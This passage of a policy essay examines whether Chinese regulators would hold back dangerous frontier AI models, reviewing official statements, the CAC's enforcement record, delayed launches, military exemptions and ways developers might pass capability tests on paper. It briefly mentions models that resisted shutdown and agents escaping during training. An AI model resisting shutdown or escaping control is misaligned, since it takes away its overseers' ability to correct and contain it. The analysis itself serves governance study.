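The article also offers some support for the opposing view. Chen describes in detail how an advanced model can find flaws in bulk and link them into a complete attack. A minister who fears that ability in an American model could recognise it in a Chinese one. A month later, the commerce ministry proposed banning exports of Chinese technology with similar abilities.

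### The answer to American calls for a slowdown

In mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI called for more moderate development of the most advanced AI. Chinese state media reacted with suspicion. On 13 September *Global Times* accused Anthropic of using a "Cold War playbook". The next day a *China Daily* editorial called the appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared the group to a club that writes its rules before naming its guests. At a press briefing that day, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI.

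A commentary on the website China-US Focus also treats Mythos mainly as a step towards American technological hegemony and tighter containment.

Sceptics can fairly take this as a sign that Beijing sees warnings about AI as moves in a contest, but the editorials mostly object to who would set the pace. *China Daily* complained that a safety framework without China would not be global. *Global Times* argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, which its editors could hardly argue if they thought the danger imaginary. Beijing also had a specific grievance. According to a PTI headline, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for curbs on China's AI development.

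The official tone changed within a day. On 15 September Guo said that AI's speed made it more important to strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control". On the day of the fearmongering charge, the CAC had also released version 3.0 of the Framework, which includes examples of models that resisted shutdown.

Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over how to frame and rank them. According to Reuters, Chinese policymakers treat AI as powerful but governable, and they have pushed since early 2026 to put it into every industry. They have not proposed the independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic wants.

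The American government was not offering a slowdown either. On 14 September President Trump compared the warnings about AI to a "global warming scam". Even if China's government had taken the danger entirely seriously, it would have had little reason to slow down alone. When Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for exchanging views on AI and communicating about accidents, according to SBS. Neither leader accepted a slower pace as the remedy.

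### The announcement of 3 November

The state planner made its widely reported announcement at a press conference on 3 November. *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), from the Chinese financial news organisation Caixin, reports it in something close to the official wording. Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the planner's department for innovation and high technology, promised to speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law. He also promised faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI's whole life cycle.

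Caixin applied "whole life cycle" only to the standards and guidelines, while SBS and Báo Mới applied it to the legislation as well. The difference matters for catastrophic risk because a law could remove the Interim Measures' exemption for research and internal use, but a standard could not. Still, safety standards that covered development would apply at an earlier stage than the CAC's present procedure.

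Foreign reports also linked the announcement to loss of control, which SBS credits to Bloomberg. The Chinese reports by Caixin, Sina and IT之家 do not quote Wang on loss of control. Sina's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对，共研安全治理标准* (2026) reports that he did mention several AI safety incidents around the world that year. He added that a Chinese model had recently helped to deal with an international emergency. He probably meant GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai that Hugging Face used to analyse the July break-in after more restricted American models had proved less useful. The reports include nothing from him about Kimi K3.

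Wang was more specific about other dangers. IT之家 quotes him on job losses, algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes, leaks of private data and emotional dependence on chatbots. The press conference was about new sources of economic growth, and he spent much of it on AI in factories, farms and offices. Xinhua's 12 November summary of the planner's AI policy put the use of AI first and governance at the end. Premier Li Qiang had followed the same order at a State Council meeting on 16 October, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线* (2026). The meeting mostly discussed applying AI and, near the end, called for holding the "bottom line" of AI safety.

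Officials had promised the AI law before:

| When in 2026 | Who | What they promised |
|---|---|---|
| March | He Rong, justice minister | Faster research on legislation for AI and other fields |
| May | Wu Zeng, vice minister of justice | Comprehensive legislation for AI's sound development |
| July | Jiang Yi, spokesman for the state planner | A faster legislative process for the AI law |
| August | Sun Xiaobo, foreign ministry official for AI | Faster research on broader AI legislation |
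| November | Wang Ruomeng, state planner | Faster work on a basic, comprehensive law |

Caixin recalls He Rong's promise. Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reports the May statement, and TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) reports the one from July. Jiang compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Five promises in about eight months may mean that leaders care about the law, or that drafters cannot agree on it. None of the officials said that the law would set limits on dangerous capabilities.

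The National Data Administration, which answers to the state planner, followed on 27 November with more detailed draft rules on data for AI. *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news service etnet, describes a section on preventing risks from what AI companies' systems produce. Companies would have to avoid content that endangers national security, infringes other people's rights or departs from "mainstream values", all long-standing concerns of the CAC. Companies that took reasonable precautions could face less liability.

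### How far the decision has gone

| Statement | Political security | Protection against foreign AI | Danger from China's own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan, February 2025 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Xi at the Politburo session, April 2025 | Possible | Yes, through self-reliance | Possible |
| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | Possible | Possible | Yes, in general terms |
| Wang Lihong, 1 September | No | Possible | Yes, in specific terms |
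| Chen Yixin, 13 September | Yes, first on his list | Yes | Very little |
| Foreign ministry, 14 and 15 September | No | Yes, against American pressure | In general terms |
| State planner, 3 November | Through deepfakes at most | Little | Possible, through life-cycle standards |
| Data administration, 27 November | Yes | No | No |

The most specific statements about models that act on their own come from the CAC and the experts around it. Xi speaks in general terms, and Chen, the minister who wrote about AI risk in the most detail, wrote mostly about enemies. Because Xi's phrase "human control" does not specify a test, a limit or an agency, a CAC official could quote it to justify testing Chinese models for hacking or to justify adding no new tests.

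Leaders' habit of putting development first is weaker evidence against restraint than it looks, because they do the same when they discuss content, and the CAC enforces its content rules anyway. The Interim Measures already give equal weight to development and security, as the law professor Zou Xuegeng notes in a *Guangming Daily* article translated in Cowhig's *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (2026). However, Zou's examples for the new AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law are face-swapping and voice-cloning fraud, which counts against a change of priorities.

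The Party also has a political reason to fear losing control of AI. Leaders who will not tolerate a news app that sets its own agenda would presumably not tolerate an AI system that ignores its operators. After a serious accident in China, they might plausibly come to see dangerous Chinese models as a threat to political security, but the approval system is supposed to work before an accident happens.

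Singer and Sheehan's cycle of tightening and loosening gives no clear forecast. China's leaders have had more confidence in Chinese AI since DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, and in the past such confidence led to tighter control. But the economy has been weak, which in the past led to looser rules. Singer and Sheehan point out that these two forces had not pulled in opposite directions since 2017. Another tightening might not address dangerous capabilities at all, since the one from 2020 to 2022 was about ideology and the power of technology companies.

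The government's response to job losses shows how it turns an AI risk into a programme. On 23 October the State Council published a draft on adapting employment policy to AI, with measures to create new occupations, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国加强AI就业替代风险预警* (2026). A comparable State Council document that addressed dangerous capabilities in Chinese models and named the agency responsible for them would be much better evidence that leaders had decided to prioritise catastrophic risk than another speech about human control.

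## Whether regulators would stop a leading Chinese model

China's leaders have not publicly told any agency to hold back a model because of its capabilities, so the best guide to how officials would treat a dangerous model is how they have treated AI companies so far. The CAC and its local offices have removed thousands of AI products and penalised staff at ByteDance, one of the country's largest technology companies. The regulators' published reasons concern content, labels, tainted data and missing filings.

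### What officials have taken offline

In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against improper uses of AI. By July officials had removed over 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, according to Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* (2026). They targeted services that had skipped the large-model filing, services with weak content filters, and data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading material for a model to learn from. They also removed nine illegal open-source datasets.

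Global Times names no leading model among the 14,000. Officials can remove an unfiled app for failing to file, without judging the model behind it. A capability test would still depend on this power, because a developer who expected to fail would be tempted to skip the filing. The datasets are a more unusual target because they are published files, not services. Officials could presumably make a Chinese website delete a model's weights in the same way, though copies abroad would remain available.

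Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that officials had dealt with more than 2,400 further websites and apps by 2 September in the campaign's second phase. This phase targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, but not hacking. The next month, CrowdStrike reported attacks in which hackers used DeepSeek's model. Ding and Anderson mention no action by a Chinese regulator over these attacks. DeepSeek could have done little about attackers who ran their own copies of the model.

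App stores do much of the enforcement. Huawei now checks generative AI registrations separately, and Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo have rechecked apps already on their platforms. In November Apple added a page where developers submit compliance declarations for generative AI apps in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). Regulators can keep a chatbot off most Chinese phones without acting against the developer's servers, but this would not affect business customers who use the model through a programming interface.

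The CAC has also acted against large companies. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases* (2026) records that in February the CAC concluded investigations into several platforms over unlabelled AI content. In April it announced action against three ByteDance products: the video editor CapCut, the companion app Catbox and the image generator Dreamina. Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, reports that local offices summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and imposed "strict penalties" on the staff responsible. Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details of the penalties, and neither report mentions a suspension.

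ByteDance could fix the problem by adding labels, which barely affects what its models can do, so the case is weak evidence of how officials would act if the remedy were to withdraw a flagship model. The penalties on individuals may be the more useful precedent. A manager who could lose his job over a false score on a hacking test has a stronger reason to test properly than a company that faces a small fine.

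### Leading models that arrived late

There is no public evidence that a Chinese regulator has held back a major model for a reason other than content. The closest cases have other explanations.

| Model | What happened | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, inside Apple Intelligence | Not yet on mainland iPhones in October 2026, two years after Apple's US launch | Chinese AI and privacy rules |
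| DeepSeek-R2 | Possible delay in 2025 | Shortage of advanced chips |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.5 | Delayed in November 2026 | American restrictions |
| Tencent's Hy4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Released in late 2026 with weaker hacking abilities | The companies' own decisions, after the draft export ban |

Apple's case is the only long wait that clearly involved Chinese approval. Reports that Apple would work with Alibaba date from early 2025. Engadget's *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* reports that Apple received clearance in July 2026 but still had not launched the service when the industry ministry approved Alibaba's models for it. Alibaba already offered Qwen to the Chinese public through its own chatbot, so officials are very unlikely to have thought the model itself too dangerous. They were more likely concerned with Apple's part in the service.

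*US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) attributes Z.ai's delay to new American rules on access to overseas data centres and to stronger measures by OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Chinese regulators played no part in the delay. The US government has probably slowed leading Chinese models more than the Chinese government has.

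The closest examples of restraint over a dangerous capability are Tencent's Hy4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both companies weakened their models' offensive hacking skills while the export ban was still a draft, which suggests that leading companies will give something up when Beijing signals that it wants them to, before any law requires it. But American companies had been limiting access to their strongest hacking models for months, and the Chinese developers may have followed them to protect their reputations. It is also unknown whether Tencent and Moonshot kept stronger versions for themselves.

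The CAC publishes only its approvals, which limits what anyone can conclude from the lack of a known refusal. If it delayed a chatbot over its score on a hacking test, the company would have no reason to announce this, and outsiders would see only a late product. Companies' safety disclosures would rarely help. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis found none for 813 of the 857 releases it examined. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch overseas first while they wait for approval at home. An observer could look for gaps between overseas and domestic launches, but would still not know what the officials objected to.

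But the secrecy is not complete. Journalists and analysts found out about the commerce ministry's meetings with developers in the summer of 2026 and about travel restrictions on DeepSeek's staff. If the CAC had kept a flagship model from Alibaba or DeepSeek off the market for months because of its abilities, the news would probably have leaked, though a delay of two or three weeks might easily have gone unnoticed.

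Chinese regulators may also have had no occasion to act. Hogue-Spears wrote in August 2026 that no Chinese laboratory had released a model in the class of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The US government had no record of pulling a leading model off the market before Mythos, and it acted within three days of that model's launch. The lack of a Chinese precedent is therefore only weak evidence that Beijing would refuse to act.

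### How the rules have given way

Regulators have a clearer record of loosening rules that companies found too burdensome. The main example is the CAC's April 2023 draft on generative AI, which set an accuracy requirement that was impossible to meet. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, while Baidu, which had already opened its Ernie Bot chatbot to invited users, lobbied quietly. Singer and Sheehan call the pushback unprecedented. In the final text, published that July, regulators instead asked providers to take "effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability.

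The weak economy gave the critics leverage. Growth had fallen to 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, a month before the final text came out. The state planner, which had gained influence in those years, also pushed for new regulations to be assessed for their effect on the economy and business confidence. A rule on dangerous capabilities would face the same assessment and much the same complaint from industry, since no developer can prove that its model will never help an attacker. Regulators might start with a ban on releasing models that have a certain ability and end up asking only for effective measures against misuse. Officials would then find it much harder to justify refusing to approve a model.

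The lobbying won companies relief from an accuracy requirement they could not meet, but the final Measures kept the rules that mattered most to the Party, including the ban on content that incites subversion or separatism.

Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone 16 days after the Measures took effect. It had released an invitation-only version in March, so it had plenty of time to prepare, and most of the public waited more than five months for the chatbot. Baidu may have chosen part of that delay to improve the product. Still, once the rules were in force, officials did not hold up one of China's leading ChatGPT competitors for long.

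Workload has also led the CAC to relax its controls, as with data-export assessments in 2024. Capability tests would probably cause a backlog sooner, because evaluators may need hundreds of attempts to measure one skill in one model. Relaxing controls can be sensible if officials drop harmless cases to concentrate on serious ones, and the CAC was reportedly considering this for AI models. The result would depend on how it defined a serious case. If officials ranked models by their influence on the public, they would test a popular chatbot before an obscure agent that could hack into a bank.

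In August 2024, the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to make filing cheaper. He also promised better standards for grading, security testing and emergency response, so he did not present the change as a retreat from safety. Approvals rose from 64 in 2023, when the procedure existed for only part of the year, to 238 in 2024.

Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may have relaxed a little about chatbots because a chatbot gives each answer to one user, while a social media post can reach millions, so an occasional wrong answer about Taiwan does not threaten the Party's control. This reasoning makes sense for opinions, but a single answer could be enough to help someone make a weapon. The CAC would therefore be wrong to extend its growing tolerance of occasional failures to dangerous capabilities.

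### What a refusal would cost

Beijing has nevertheless hurt its own companies badly when its leaders thought the aim justified it. Between 2020 and 2022 the authorities stopped the payments company Ant Group's share offering at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. They investigated the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after its listing in the United States and crippled a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. AI companies pay for keyword lists, test questions and monitoring staff, and accept delays, because the Party cares about what chatbots tell people. In 2026 the state planner undid Meta's purchase of Manus, a deal worth at least $2 billion.

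People who think the CAC's approval process could restrain dangerous models can make a good case from this record. Chinese officials impose large losses for the sake of control, and companies obey. If the leaders came to fear a model's abilities as much as they fear dissent, refusing to approve it would fit their past behaviour.

One counterargument is that censorship leaves most of a model's useful abilities intact. According to Hogue-Spears, Kimi K3 scores near the top on coding and on tasks that a model carries out on its own, even after three years of content rules. A strict limit on hacking ability would remove part of what customers pay for.

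The state would also lose if regulators stopped a leading model. Local governments and state-owned companies are building services on Chinese models, and the north-eastern province of Liaoning wants an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. The armed forces and intelligence agencies have obvious uses for a model that can break into foreign networks. Charles Li, chief analyst at the security research organisation TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly views such abilities as strategic assets. A government with that view will try to keep these abilities from foreigners, but has little reason to stop its own developers from building them.

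Officials have treated DeepSeek much as Li's view would predict. Singer and Sheehan cite 2025 reports that authorities in Zhejiang, the company's home province, screened investors before they could meet its leaders and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets. These heavy controls protected DeepSeek's abilities and had nothing to do with content, and nothing in the reports suggests that officials wanted to limit those abilities.

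The earlier crackdown is also an imperfect precedent because tutoring companies did not help China compete with the United States. Singer and Sheehan add that China's leaders had more room for a crackdown at the time. The economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021, and many in the Party believed China had caught up in AI. China loosened the rules when growth fell and ChatGPT showed that Chinese developers were behind.

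How much a capability limit would hurt a company depends on its form. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, considers removing offensive hacking material from a model's training "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", though he says no method removes all the risk. A company could still do well selling such a model to the public. A few weeks of extra tests would be roughly as much of a burden as the content filing is now. A ban on publishing weights would hurt more, because open models have won Chinese companies users around the world. An order to stop training a model, or to stop using it inside the company, would deprive the company of the capability itself, and nothing in the CAC's record resembles such an order.

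Beijing would therefore probably be much more willing to accept weaker public versions of a model or short delays than a halt, but these measures would do little about an agent that escapes during training.

### Developers outside the filing

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts a state laboratory that builds a model for its own research, so some of the people best placed to build dangerous systems never have to deal with the CAC. Academic institutions built about a fifth of the models in 36kr's 2024 count. A state laboratory that opened a chatbot to the public would have to file it, just as a company would.

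The armed forces and the security agencies do not need to offer their systems to the public. A military unit could take a company's open-weight model, train it further to attack networks and use it without telling the CAC. Removing the exemption for internal use would hardly change this, because an internet regulator is in no position to inspect the military. The People's Liberation Army answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs.

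The draft export rules also support this. The ministries would ban exports of high-performing agents for defence and core government work without limiting their use in China, so they evidently consider these systems valuable enough to protect. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts military uses, so China is not unusual in this.

A stronger test for dangerous capabilities could even help the security agencies acquire them. If the CAC found a company's model too good at hacking for public release, the state would also learn from its report where to find an excellent hacking tool. Hogue-Spears expects government agencies and trusted institutions to be the first users of China's most capable models. President Trump's June 2026 order creates a similar overlap in the United States by letting the director of the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic spying, decide which models fall under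 the voluntary testing scheme.

Commanders do have their own reason to avoid systems that might ignore orders, and the Party insists on its control of the army, so they may test military AI carefully. Any such tests are secret and would check that a weapon works as its commanders intend, so a model that helps its operators shut down a foreign power grid would pass.

### Compliance on paper

Companies might also satisfy a capability rule without doing what its drafters intended. The rules on training data may have the same problem. Bit Wise heard doubts that officials could enforce them and thinks companies may be able to fake some of the paperwork.

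The rules on political answers are harder to evade, because officials can type in a question and read the reply, and provincial offices often demand better scores than the national standard does. Local officials are strict about what they can check themselves. A report on a model's hacking ability would be more like a record of training data, because an official reading it could not see how the company produced it.

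A developer who wanted to pass could give the model only a few attempts at each task, or test an early version and launch a later one. It could also file a weak model for the public and reserve the strong one for business customers, whose use usually falls outside the large-model filing. Some of this might happen without intent to deceive, because a team under pressure to launch has little reason to spend another month looking for abilities it doesn't want to find.

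Open weights would make a false report easier to expose. Once a company had published a model, a state institute could run its own tests and compare the results with the report. By then officials could not recall the model, but they could penalise the staff who signed the report, as they did over ByteDance's labels. Developers who expected such a check would be more careful the next time.

Local officials would also need to want the truth. Singer and Sheehan describe provincial governments that compete for investment and use AI projects to show Beijing how capable they are. During the 2026 campaign, Zhejiang did inspect how companies audit their models and secure their training data. But Zhejiang is home to both Alibaba and DeepSeek. If its cyberspace office doubted a hacking score from either of them, it would have to challenge a company that other provincial officials were working hard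 to protect.
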